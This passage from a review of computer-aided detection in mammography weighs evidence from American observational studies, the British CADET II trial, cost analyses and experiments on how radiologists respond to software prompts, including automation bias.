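*Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*, which Fenton's group published in July 2011, partly addressed the complaint about numbers. It covered 1.6 million film mammograms of 684,956 women between 1998 and 2006. According to NEJM Clinician, 25 of the 90 facilities had adopted CAD and used it for an average of 27.5 months, and 1,013 of the 7,722 women with cancer had a mammogram read with CAD. That is six times as many such women as in the 2007 study. The two studies are not independent, because both used the consortium's records from overlapping years.

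At the clinics that adopted CAD, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Both changes were statistically significant but much smaller than those reported in 2007. According to Health Imaging's report on the *JNCI* study, specificity rose significantly over the same years at facilities that never adopted CAD, so the half-point drop somewhat understates how much specificity worsened at the clinics with CAD relative to the others.

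Fenton's group adjusted for differences between women and clinics and reported its results as odds ratios. The odds of catching a cancer are the chance of catching it divided by the chance of missing it, so they are 80/20, or 4, at 80% sensitivity and 88/12, or 7.3, at 88%. The odds ratio is the odds with CAD divided by the odds without it, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The FDA's claim that ImageChecker raised detection from 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88 therefore amounts to an odds ratio of 7.3/4, or about 1.8.

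The 2011 study found an odds ratio of 1.06 for sensitivity (confidence interval 0.84 to 1.33). The small rise came from DCIS, and the ratio for invasive cancer was 0.96 (0.75 to 1.24). The odds ratio for specificity was 0.87 (0.85 to 0.89), so healthy women were slightly but clearly more likely to get a false alarm. Taylor and colleagues note that the invasive cancers at the CAD clinics were not smaller, at an earlier stage or less likely to have reached the lymph nodes. Fenton's group concluded that CAD, as clinics were then using it, "may have little or no impact on breast cancer mortality", according to MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy*.

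The researchers still knew only when a facility had started using CAD, not whether a radiologist had used it on a particular film. If some radiologists at CAD clinics read without it, the study would have understated its benefits and harms. A larger objection was that the films and the software were becoming obsolete. By 2011 most American clinics had digital machines, and CAD manufacturers had updated their software several times.

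### Medicare patients, 2013

The most favourable result for CAD came from Fenton too, although Yee, in *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*, described him as one of its most prominent sceptics. *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection* (2013) followed 163,099 women aged 67 to 89 who had 409,459 mammograms between 2001 and 2006. Medicare's claims show whether a clinic billed for CAD, and cancer registries supplied the diagnoses. The claims did not contain the radiologists' reports, so this study has no sensitivity or recall rate. It measured what happened to the women afterwards:

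| Outcome | Odds ratio with CAD (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| DCIS | 1.17 (1.11–1.23) |
| Invasive cancer | 1.00 (0.97–1.03) |
| Stage I or II instead of III or IV, among invasive cancers | 1.27 (1.14–1.41) |
| Diagnostic mammogram, women without cancer | 1.28 (1.27–1.29) |
| Ultrasound, women without cancer | 1.07 (1.06–1.09) |
| Biopsy, women without cancer | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |

The stage result, the same number of invasive cancers caught sooner, is what a useful second reader should produce. If 85% of invasive cancers were at stage I or II without CAD, an odds ratio of 1.27 would raise that to about 88%, a difference of about three in every 100 women with invasive cancer.

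The link between CAD and earlier-stage cancers in the Medicare study may not be due to CAD. In Fenton's 2007 data, women at clinics that adopted CAD had been screened more recently than women elsewhere, and women who are screened regularly tend to have their cancers found early with or without CAD. The Medicare researchers could adjust only for information in the claims. The 2011 study, which had more detail about each mammogram, found no difference in stage. Both findings may be right, though, because the Medicare women were older than the women in the consortium.

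The extra DCIS is harder to count as a benefit. In the 2007 study, about one mammogram in 1,000 at clinics without CAD led to a diagnosis of DCIS, so a 17% increase would mean one more diagnosis for every 6,000 women screened. A woman in her late seventies may die of something else long before such a lesion becomes dangerous, and treatment has its own harms. According to *Is CAD Enhanced Mammography Effective*, Fenton and his co-author Elmore hoped the study would encourage research on telling harmless early cancers from those likely to progress.

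### Digital mammograms, 2015

Constance Lehman, Diana Buist and their colleagues addressed the objections about old film, old software and inexperience. They studied 625,625 mammograms, all digital, from 323,973 women screened between 2003 and 2009 at 66 facilities in the consortium. The 271 radiologists used CAD on 495,818 of the mammograms.

| (95% intervals in brackets) | With CAD | Without CAD |
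|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% (83.6–86.9) | 87.3% (84.5–89.7) |
| Specificity | 91.6% (91.0–92.2) | 91.4% (90.6–92.0) |
| Women recalled | 8.7% (8.1–9.4) | 9.1% (8.4–9.8) |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.06 (3.8–4.4) | 4.10 (3.6–4.6) |
| DCIS found per 1,000 | 1.19 (1.0–1.3) | 0.95 (0.7–1.2) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 0.76 (0.68–0.84) | 0.62 (0.50–0.78) |

The only clear difference was again in DCIS, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.39 (1.03 to 1.87). The researchers did not report biopsies. The results stayed the same when they excluded each radiologist's first year of using CAD. This answers the objection that radiologists need time to learn CAD much better than the analysis by Fenton's group, which could exclude only three months.

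The two groups of women differed in race and screening history. Of the mammograms read with CAD, 83% came from non-Hispanic white women, against 49% of those read without it. Women in the CAD group were also more likely to have had a mammogram a year earlier (73% against 58%), which lowers measured sensitivity because the earlier mammogram has already caught the cancers that are easy to find. The researchers adjusted for both differences. Among women screened a year before, who made up most of the total, sensitivity was 83.2% with CAD and 84.0% without.

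Lehman's group separately analyzed the 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without, to reduce the effect of differences between radiologists. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD (81.0 to 85.6) and 89.6% without it (86.0 to 93.1), with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.53 (0.29 to 0.97), so the same radiologists seemed to miss more cancers when they used the software. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute warned in a 2015 press release, *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening*, that CAD "may miss cancers".

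That warning goes further than the evidence supports, and Lehman's group urged caution about the result. The result comes from one of many subgroup analyses, and its confidence interval only just excludes 1. The 107 radiologists read 45,990 mammograms without CAD, about 430 each, which would include roughly two women with cancer per radiologist. Half of the radiologists used CAD on at least 93% of their mammograms, so for them the mammograms read without it were exceptions, perhaps from a second workplace with different patients.

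The three consortium studies can be put side by side:

| Study | Women with cancer whose mammograms were read with CAD | Odds ratio for sensitivity (95% interval) | False alarms per 1,000 women without cancer, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues, 2007 | 156 | 1.46 (0.81–2.63) | 30 more |
| Fenton and colleagues, 2011 | 1,013 | 1.06 (0.84–1.33) | 5 more |
| Lehman and colleagues, 2015 | 2,520 | 0.81 (0.60–1.10) | 2 fewer |

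The 2007 study could not rule out the odds ratio of 1.8 implied by the FDA's claim, but the two later studies did. The later studies also found almost no extra false alarms. Better software, digital images and experience may explain some of this, since radiologists who learn to dismiss nearly every mark will avoid the false alarms but find few extra cancers.

The way these studies measured sensitivity is somewhat unfair to CAD. The researchers counted a cancer as missed only if it was found within a year. If a radiologist overlooked a cancer and found it at the next mammogram more than a year later, it did not count as a miss, although R2 had promised to find such cancers a year sooner. This benefit would show up in the stage of the cancers, on which the 2011 and 2013 studies had conflicting results. CAD should also have reduced the number of interval cancers, because some of those are visible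 on the previous mammogram, but Lehman's group found no such reduction.

### Readers who gained and readers who lost

CAD can help some radiologists and hurt others even when its average effect is zero. If it raised the sensitivity of five radiologists in a practice of ten by eight percentage points and lowered that of the other five by eight, researchers studying the whole practice would find no average difference. Half of the women would be getting better screening and half worse, and the practice could do better by giving the software only to the first five radiologists.

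Radiologists also vary this much in the laboratory. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, 19 radiologists read the same 120 cases, including 31 interval cancers, with and without CAD. With CAD, 17 of them found 11% to 88% more of the cancers, and all 19 recalled 5% to 94% more women. Some of that spread is chance, since each reader had only 31 cancers to find, but the radiologists also used the same marks on the same films very differently.

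It is almost impossible to tell in an ordinary clinic which radiologists benefit from CAD. Showing reliably that CAD had raised one radiologist's sensitivity from 80% to 88% would require mammograms from about 330 women with cancer read without CAD, and from another 330 read with it. A radiologist who reads 2,000 screening mammograms a year sees about ten women with cancer, so the comparison would take about 33 years without CAD and another 33 with it.

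Researchers can group radiologists by volume or experience instead, as CAD's supporters did with the Pittsburgh data. The consortium had enough mammograms to repeat that test properly, but the large studies did not settle the matter. Fenton's group adjusted for the number of mammograms each radiologist read in its 2007 analysis, which removes the influence of volume on the average but does not show whether low-volume readers gain more from CAD. Lehman's group could not take radiologists' experience into account. The possibility that CAD helps low-volume readers more is the objection these studies answer least well, and the one that mattered most to a small clinic deciding whether to buy it.

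Gains and losses can also cancel out for a single radiologist, who may catch one cancer because the software marked it and miss another because it did not. Later experiments tested this possibility directly.

### The trial that nobody ran

A large trial that randomly assigned women or mammograms to CAD could have avoided most of these arguments. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reported such a trial in Britain, with 31,057 women, but the trial compared one reader using CAD with two readers, not with the single unaided reader usual in America.

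One obstacle to measuring CAD's effect on sensitivity was the size of study required, which Fenton's group estimated in 2007 at about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD. At 5.5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, each half would include about 2,000 women with cancer, roughly enough to confirm a 3.6-point gain in sensitivity. None of the observational studies came close to that number in both groups. Lehman's study had 2,520 women with cancer in the CAD group but only 639 in the group read without CAD.

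A cheaper study could have had two radiologists read each mammogram independently, one with CAD and one without, following the approach of the Australian trial of PAPNET. The large American trial of digital mammography published in 2005 similarly took both a film and a digital mammogram of each woman. For CAD, the extra expense would have been a second radiologist's time.

Such a trial would have cost little compared with what the country was already spending on CAD. At Medicare's 2003 fee of $19.13, CAD on 375,000 mammograms would have cost about $7 million, a fifth of what Medicare spent on screening CAD in 2008 alone. Lack of incentive probably explains the absence of a trial better than cost does. Once Medicare was paying for CAD, manufacturers had little to gain from a good result and could lose from a bad one. Clinics that owned the machine would have had to give up the fee for half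 of their patients.

Researchers outside the industry wanted better evidence. Fenton complained in 2007 that the software "has proliferated so widely before we are certain of its benefits", and his group called for larger studies. By then, clinics without CAD were already becoming hard to find. In the consortium, the share of screening mammograms that were digital and read with CAD rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012.

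## The British trial of one reader with CAD against two readers

American clinics bought CAD to help radiologists who worked alone. In Britain two people already read each mammogram, so researchers there wanted to know whether a program could replace one of them. To do so, one reader with CAD had to find as many cancers as two readers, without sending many more healthy women for further tests.

The NHS Breast Screening Programme invited women aged 50 to 70 every three years and screened about 1.9 million a year. Some areas sent invitations late because they had too few experts to read the films, according to Cancer Research UK's *Mammograms read by computers will boost cancer detection and reduce doctors workload* (2008). Radiographers (the staff who take the X-rays) and other trained non-radiologists already did 47% of the reading, according to *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective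 in screening mammography?* by Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011). The programme also planned to widen the age range to 47–73. At Guerriero and colleagues' estimate of 58.5 seconds per reading, dropping one of the two readers would have saved about 31,000 hours of skilled work a year.

*Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* reports two early experiments for the NHS, in which Taylor, Champness and colleagues tested ImageChecker with radiologists and radiographers. In the first, ImageChecker's marks made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity. Taylor and colleagues suggested that the software put too many marks on normal films, missed subtle cancers and gave readers no help in judging what it had marked. They concluded in 2005 that they had not made the case for CAD in the NHS programme, though they thought it might have an effect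 in routine use that an experiment could not detect.

### Rereading the films of 1996

Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen and her colleagues ran a much larger test on old films. Eight radiologists used ImageChecker to reread 10,267 mammograms from 1996, with one radiologist reading each case. Two people had read each mammogram in the original screening. Using old films let the researchers count cancers found years later as well as those that screening had found in 1996.

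Ridley (2006), in *CAD boosts single reading of mammograms*, reports that one reader with CAD picked out 49.1% of the cancers, while the original two readers had picked out 42.6%. Both figures are low because many of the cancers were diagnosed only after the 1996 screen. Of the 230 cancers, the reader with CAD caught 25 that the pair had missed, and the pair had caught 10 that the reader with CAD missed.

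Hologic, which owned ImageChecker by then, announced the result under the headline *U.K. Study Reports 6.5% More Breast Cancers Detected By Radiologists*. The 6.5 is a difference in percentage points. Going from about 98 cancers to 113 is an increase of 15%, which Hologic also reported. But the company left out the recall rates. The reader with CAD recalled 8.6% of women, about a third more than the 6.5% recalled by the original pair.

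The comparison favoured CAD in other ways too. The 1996 readers were doing their ordinary work, while the later readers knew that the set held extra cancers and that their decisions would affect nobody. When a radiologist with CAD judged something probably benign, the radiologist and another reader discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman, so the single reader had some human help.

Most of the gain may have had little to do with the software. *The Effect of CAD Prompts on Reader Behaviour* (2005), an earlier conference paper by Gilbert's group, examined the same films in more detail. Its count seems to cover a larger set of 323 cancers, of which the reader with CAD found 37 that the original pair had missed. ImageChecker had marked only 16 of the 37, and the readers found the other 21 without a mark. The researchers suggested that simply re-examining a mammogram may improve performance,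 but they had no group of single readers without CAD to test this.

Gilbert's group concluded that it would now be ethical to test CAD on women whose care depended on the result.

### CADET II

The Computer-Aided Detection Evaluation Trial II, or CADET II, recruited 31,057 women at three English screening centres between September 2006 and August 2007. The researchers randomly assigned 1,152 of them to double reading, 1,182 to one reader with CAD, and the other 28,723 to both. *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (Yee, 2008) reports 12 and eight cancers in the two small groups, too few to compare. The researchers presumably included these groups to stop readers from assuming that someone else would always check the same films.

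The main comparison therefore came from women whose films went through both procedures, 28,204 of them in the final analysis:

| | Reader with CAD recalled the woman | Reader with CAD did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Two readers recalled the woman** | 170 cancers | 29 cancers |
| **Two readers did not** | 28 cancers | unknown |

Double reading found 199 of the 227 cancers (87.7%), and one reader with CAD found 198 (87.2%). These percentages overstate sensitivity because they leave out the cancers that both methods missed, but this does not change the one-cancer difference between them. As in the Australian trial of PAPNET, the difference depends entirely on the cases where the methods disagreed. Here, 29 cancers were found only by double reading and 28 only by the reader with CAD.

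The two methods differed by one cancer, but chance could have hidden a larger difference. The confidence interval runs from 7.4 percentage points in favour of double reading to 6.6 points in favour of CAD, which means one reader with CAD could find anywhere from 17 fewer cancers to 15 more. If it found 17 fewer in every 28,204 women, the national programme, which was finding just over 15,000 cancers a year, would find about 1,100 fewer.

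The recall rate differed more clearly, at 3.9% with CAD and 3.4% with double reading. The reader with CAD recalled about 140 more women in the trial, which would be 9,500 more a year nationally. Of the women recalled by the reader with CAD, 18.0% had cancer, compared with 21.1% of those recalled by double reading.

### The cancers each method missed

Jonathan James and colleagues reviewed the films of the 227 cancers to see what kind each method tended to miss. Yee (2010), in *Double readers top CAD in finding breast tissue deformities*, gives the counts for the 219 whose type they could establish:

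| Appearance on the mammogram | Found only by two readers | Found only with CAD | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 13 | 16 | 116 |
| Calcifications | 6 | 7 | 41 |
| Distorted tissue pattern | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Area denser than in the other breast | 1 | 3 | 2 |

James had expected CAD to give the single reader an advantage with calcifications, which it marks very well. It did not, probably because two experienced readers seldom overlook them either. CAD's main weakness was distortion, where the tissue is pulled out of shape without a central mass. *Mammographic features of breast cancers at single reading* reports that the software, which relied on a dense centre to recognise a lesion, marked only half of the distortions, against 87% of the masses and all of the calcifications. Seven cancers against one is a small count, but it fits the way the program worked.

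In 68% of the cancers that only double reading caught, the software had marked the right place but the single reader had dismissed the mark, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography CAD recalls baffle CADET II researchers*. Better marking would therefore have recovered only some of the cancers that the single reader missed. Gilbert's group looked for a pattern in the dismissals, but lesion size, breast density and the number of marks did not explain them, according to AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored*.

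### What it would have cost

Guerriero and colleagues, who included Gilbert, worked out whether replacing the second reader would save money:

extra cost per 1,000 women = 1,000 × (cost of reading with CAD − cost of double reading) + 1,000 × (difference in recall rate) × (cost of assessing a recalled woman)

At an average of £153 for each assessment, the difference of half a percentage point in recalls came to about £764. The rest depended partly on the size of the screening unit:

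| Change in cost per 1,000 women | 30,000–40,000 women a year | 20,000–30,000 | 5,000–20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −£1,176 | −£1,176 | −£1,176 |
| Buying and upgrading CAD | +£475 | +£496 | +£764 |
| Maintenance | +£144 | +£148 | +£217 |
| Training | +£20 | +£20 | +£20 |
| Assessing more women | +£764 | +£764 | +£764 |
| **Total** | **+£227** | **+£253** | **+£590** |

At units of average size or larger, the extra recalls cost more than the equipment. If the recall rates had differed by 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.5, CAD would have saved £76 per 1,000 women at the largest units. When Guerriero and colleagues varied all the uncertain figures together, CAD had at most an 8% chance of saving money.

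The model also favoured CAD by using the same reading time, 58.5 seconds, with and without it. If checking the marks took another 23 seconds, as it did for the five radiologists in the study that Masud and colleagues summarise, the extra time would have added about £460 to the cost per 1,000 women.

At £253 per 1,000 women, the total comes to about £480,000 a year, which is still small for a national programme. An average unit would have spent about £88 on CAD and extra assessments to free each hour of reading, which cost £71 in staff time. That might have been worthwhile for a unit that could not hire a second reader. AuntMinnie's *Jury is still out on U.K. CAD utilization* reports a similar argument from Gilbert in 2005, that CAD could be extremely useful in centres with acute shortages. But units would also have needed staff to assess the extra women recalled.

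The NHS was already easing its shortage of readers by training radiographers to read films, which weakened the financial case for CAD. At the largest units, CAD would have saved £320 per 1,000 women if radiologists did all the reading, but would have cost an extra £849 if cheaper non-radiologists did it all. The £849 may be too low, because the model used one recall rate for all readers, while in CADET II radiographers recalled 5.1% of women and radiologists 3.4%.

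By January 2011 the NHS programme had not introduced single reading with CAD, and most of its units still used film and double reading. CADET II gave it little reason to change, since the best it could expect was to find the same number of cancers with more recalls and slightly higher costs. The trial had also tested CAD on film, which the government had committed in December 2007 to replacing with digital machines. The NHS has since returned to the idea with deep-learning software. In a retrospective study of 125,000 women, using such a program as the second reader raised detection from 7.54 to 9.33 cancers per 1,000, according to HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload*.

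### Adding a person or adding a program

Most other studies compared CAD or a second person with one reader alone. Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection*, pooled ten studies of CAD and 17 of double reading. These are the confidence intervals for the odds ratios, compared with a single reader:

| Added to one reader | Cancers detected | Women recalled |
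|---|---|---|
| A second person, with arbitration of disagreements | 1.02–1.15 | 0.92–0.96 |
| CAD | 0.96–1.13 | 1.09–1.12 |

The midpoints of the ranges are about 8% more cancers with a second person and 4% more with CAD, but the ranges overlap too much to establish that a person finds more than CAD does. The recall rates differ much more clearly. A second person with arbitration reduced recalls by about 6%, while CAD raised them by about 10%, though the effect varied widely between studies.

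Arbitration probably explains much of that difference, because it can overrule a recall that only one reader wanted. CAD can only point out more places to look, and nothing in the procedure cancels a recall the radiologist has already decided on. Gilbert told Yee that centres using CAD should also arbitrate to keep recalls low. But the program marks most normal mammograms, so sending every disagreement between it and the reader to another person would bring back most of the work that CAD was meant to save.

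Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, looked for studies that compared the two methods directly in screening. Out of 1,049 abstracts they found four:

| Study | Women | Cancers found, CAD v two readers | Women recalled, CAD v two readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADET II | 28,204 | 7.02 v 7.06 per 1,000 | 3.9% v 3.4% |
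| Gromet (US) | 231,221 | 4.20 v 4.46 per 1,000 | 10.6% v 11.9% |
| Georgian-Smith (US) | 6,381 | 2.0 v 2.4 per 1,000 | 7.9% v 7.9% |
| Khoo (UK) | 6,111 | 91.5% v 98.4% of those found | 6.1% v 5.0% |

In all four studies, two readers found slightly more cancers than one reader with CAD, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In Gromet's study, sensitivity was higher with CAD (90.4%) than with two readers (88.0%), but the two groups were different women. Azavedo and colleagues rated only CADET II as adequate in quality, but noted its incomplete follow-up and the unusual experience of its readers. They judged the evidence insufficient to show that CAD could replace a second radiologist.

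### Equal to two readers, no better than one

The British and American results appear to conflict. If two readers find more cancers than one, and one reader with CAD finds as many as two, then CAD must help a single reader. But the large American studies found that it hardly helped.

Much of the conflict disappears once we account for the uncertainty in CADET II. If two readers find 8% more cancers than one, a single reader without CAD would have found about 184 of the trial's cancers, 15 fewer than the 199 that double reading found. The trial could not rule out that one reader with CAD would find 17 fewer than two readers. Its result is therefore compatible with CAD matching a second reader and, just barely, with CAD adding nothing. An extra single reading of the same films without CAD would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

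The readers also differed. Everyone who read for CADET II had at least six years' experience and read more than 5,000 mammograms a year. Such experienced readers may come close to matching a pair even without CAD. AuntMinnie reports that the least experienced readers in the trial found more cancers when reading alone with CAD than in double reading, but also recalled more women. It adds that the increase in cancers found could have been due to chance.

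Recall policy also matters. Without CAD, radiologists in the American study of 2015 recalled 9.1% of women, nearly three times the British rate. Readers who recall that many women have probably already recalled many of those whose films a program would mark, so CAD has less to add. In CADET II, the reader with CAD found about as many cancers as the pair but recalled about 15% more women. If the pair could also have recalled that many women, they would probably have found more than 199 cancers.

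The rule for combining two readers can reverse whether CAD or double reading recalls more women. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003) simulated double reading by pairing their 19 Italian radiologists in all 171 possible ways and counting a case as recalled if either radiologist recalled it. The pairs recalled 26.1% of the healthy women, against 23.9% for one radiologist with CAD, and found 46.1% of the cancers against 42.1%. CAD looked more cautious than double reading in Florence because, under this rule, a second radiologist could only add recalls.

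## Experiments on how readers use computer prompts

A radiologist using CAD sees dozens of marks in a morning's reading, nearly all of them on normal tissue, whereas a colleague's second opinion is a single verdict on the films. Researchers call the marks prompts. A prompt helps only if it falls on a cancer that the reader has missed and the reader then believes the prompt. Experiments have measured how often both happen, and have found that prompts also change how people read the rest of the film.

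### The odds that a prompt is right

In the earlier example of 1,000 screened women, the radiologist finds four of the five cancers and misses one among the 900 women not recalled. Burhenne's group found that ImageChecker marked 77% of missed cancers. For false marks, Muralidhar and colleagues cite a study that counted an average of 1.80 for each woman with a normal digital mammogram. Among the 900 women, that gives:

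marks on a missed cancer = 1 × 0.77 = 0.77

marks on normal tissue = 899 × 1.80 = 1,618

The radiologist has to dismiss about 2,100 false marks for each one worth acting on. An NIH news release on Fenton's 2007 study gives a similar figure, about 2,000 for every real cancer marked. A ratio this high applies only to cancers that the radiologist has missed. Counting the four recalled cancers as well lowers it to about 400 false marks per cancer, but marks on those four add nothing. The ratio is worse where cancer is rarer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the North American rate at three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened, which would mean roughly 3,000 false marks for each useful one.

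A radiologist who reads 2,000 screening mammograms a year would see a useful mark about once every eight months. If the radiologist believed even one in 200 false marks, they would call back eight more healthy women per 1,000 screened.

The marks can also be counted by woman. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, which used British screening films from 1996, found at least one prompt on 64% of cases. If that share applies to the healthy women, the 900 divide like this:

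| | At least one mark | No marks |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| No cancer | 575 | 324 |
| Chance of cancer | about 1 in 750 | about 1 in 1,400 |

The chance is 1 in 900 before the marks appear. A mark somewhere on the films barely raises it, but having no marks lowers it by more than a third, so experienced users have some reason to find unmarked films reassuring.

### Correct prompts that readers dismissed

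In *Clinically missed cancer*, Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues (2012) tested whether radiologists recognise the rare prompts that are useful. Eight radiologists read 300 film examinations with and without CAD. Of these, 234 were normal and 66 contained a cancer that the original reader had missed. With CAD, sensitivity rose by 9.9% and the recall rate by 12.1%. On average the radiologists ignored 71% of the correct prompts.

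The researchers also calculated a combined score, roughly the chance that a reader rates a cancer as more suspicious than anything on a normal examination. It rose from 0.641 to 0.659, but the confidence interval for the change just included zero. Much of the gain in sensitivity may therefore have come from readers being more willing to recall patients.

Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty dismissing breast CAD* appears to describe the same experiment. It reports about 600 incorrect prompts, or nine for each missed cancer. Even at that ratio, the radiologists rejected most of the correct prompts. In a clinic, with thousands of false prompts for each useful one, they would have more reason to reject a prompt.

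If radiologists in a clinic acted on 29% of correct prompts, the 0.77 useful marks per 1,000 women would lead them to find 0.22 more cancers, or one for every 4,500 women. That is about 6% more than they find alone. This estimate assumes that the prompts do no harm elsewhere, and the large American studies did not find a gain that large.

Diagnostic Imaging suggested that CAD would work better if it also indicated how likely a spot was to be malignant, which might help with cancers that a reader has seen and judged harmless. It also reported a separate study in which the software marked 65% of masses in only one of the two views, so a correct prompt often had no matching mark in the other view.

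Prompts may affect confidence more often than decisions. Masud and colleagues summarise a study in which CAD changed the radiologist's conclusion in five of 267 cases. It changed the radiologist's confidence in 59, raising it in 38 and lowering it in 21.

### The cancers that the program left unmarked

The 19 Florence radiologists read their 120 cases without prompts, then read them again one to two weeks later with prompts from a program made by CADx, a competitor of R2. Sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the share of healthy women recalled rose from 16.9% to 23.9%.

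Both increases depend on how Ciatto and colleagues scored the second reading. If a radiologist had recalled a woman on the first reading, they counted her as recalled with CAD too, whatever the radiologist decided later. They counted a new recall only if the program had marked the lesion. CAD could therefore raise the number of cancers detected but not lower it. This rule matches the instructions for CAD, under which radiologists should not drop a finding because the program did not mark it.

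The radiologists did drop findings. The program left 16 of the 31 cancers unmarked, which gave 304 readings of unmarked cancers in each session. The radiologists suspected cancer in 77 of these readings without prompts but in only 31 with them, a loss of 46. The reported gain from CAD was 58 readings, from 190 to 248 out of 589. If the second session were scored as the radiologists actually read it, they would have at most 202 detections, or 34.3%, against 32.2% without prompts. The recall rate would probably also be lower, because the scoring rule kept every false alarm from the first session.

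Even the reported gain would shrink to less than one percentage point in real screening, by Ciatto and colleagues' own estimate. In the Florence programme, about 25% of cancers appeared between screens. On the earlier film, 11.9% of those had shown a clear abnormality and 26.1% only faint signs. CAD had raised detection of the two kinds by 12.4 and 8.4 percentage points:

gain in sensitivity = 0.25 × (0.119 × 12.4 + 0.261 × 8.4) = 0.9 points

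With five cancers per 1,000 women, that is one more cancer found for every 22,000 women screened.

A British experiment tested what happens when CAD fails. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled 60 cases, half of them cancers, from films that R2 supplied. They deliberately included 20 cancers on which ImageChecker had failed, a far higher proportion than usual. Twenty readers who knew the software from an earlier trial read the cases with its prompts, without being warned that it would do worse this time. Their sensitivity was only 52%, so the researchers asked 19 other readers to read the same films without prompts, and they reached 68%.

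| Cancers | Readers with CAD | Readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| ImageChecker marked the cancer (10) | 81% | 90% |
| ImageChecker marked only other places (11) | 53% | 66% |
| ImageChecker marked nothing (9) | 21% | 46% |

Some of this gap may have nothing to do with the software. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the group with CAD also did nine points worse on the correctly marked cancers, though that difference was not statistically significant. If those nine points reflect a general difference between the groups, subtracting them leaves a loss of four points where the marks were in the wrong place and 16 points where there were none. Six senior readers later judged six of the cancers probably invisible on the films. Without those six cancers, the gap on unmarked cancers was still 21 points, 33% with CAD against 54% without.

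This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output, or lack of output, without enough checking. Alberdi and colleagues thought it could arise in two ways. Readers might search an unmarked film less thoroughly, or they might see something doubtful and take the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless. They also noted that relying on a missing mark may be reasonable when most films carry false marks. But an unmarked film lowers the chance of a missed cancer only from 1 in 900 to 1 in 1,400, which is weak grounds for dismissing a lesion the reader has seen.

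The readers did not reliably notice that the program had become worse. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, and five found its prompts more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

### Stronger and weaker readers

In that earlier trial, 50 British readers had each read 180 cases both with and without ImageChecker, and their average performance had not changed. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the data to see whether gains and losses had cancelled out. They measured the difficulty of each cancer by the share of readers who missed it without CAD, and gave each reader a score:

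discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls women at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76 without CAD.

For the 44 lower-scoring readers, CAD raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six best readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). On average, each of the 44 found about 0.7 more easy cancers with CAD, and each of the six found about two fewer hard ones.

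The result for the best readers is uncertain. Povyakalo and colleagues set the dividing lines after looking at the results, and called their analysis exploratory. People chosen for a good score also usually do less well the next time, with or without a computer. The researchers doubted that this explained the six best readers' 14.5-point fall on the hard cancers, because discriminating ability was only weakly related to sensitivity across the 50 readers. But without CAD the six had found 40% of the hard cancers, against 29% for the others, so it may still explain part of their fall to about 26%.

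ImageChecker correctly marked 37 of the 45 easy cancers (82%), which readers seldom need help finding, but only four of the 15 hard ones (27%).

A Korean experiment found no sign that computer-aided detection (CAD) harmed specialists' reading. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* (Jung, Kang and colleagues, 2014), seven breast radiologists and 13 trainees read 100 digital mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. With CAD, the specialists' sensitivity rose from 81.1% to 84.3% and their specificity from 70.8% to 73.3%. The trainees' sensitivity rose from 75.4% to 78.0%, but their specificity fell from 73.3% to 69.6%. None of these changes was statistically significant. Both groups read faster with CAD, the specialists by about 17 minutes per set and the trainees by about 26.

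In these experiments, experience did not reliably predict which readers benefited from CAD. In Florence, a radiologist's sensitivity without CAD also did not predict how much they gained from it.

### How prompts change the search

Eye tracking shows how prompts can lead people to overlook unmarked targets. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, recorded the eye movements of 47 people without medical training who looked for targets hidden in visual noise. A simulated CAD system helped some of them by marking 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. When the marks showed where a target might be, people found more targets overall than those working without marks, but they missed more of the unmarked targets and searched less of the image. In a second experiment, the marks showed what an object was.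 They brought no benefit and no significant loss on unmarked targets, but people again searched less of the image.

The FDA's rule that radiologists must finish their own reading before seeing the marks should limit this effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared that order with showing the prompts from the start and with letting people choose whether to see them. People who searched first missed fewer cancers than people who saw the prompts from the start, and raised no more false alarms. When people could choose, few called up the prompts.

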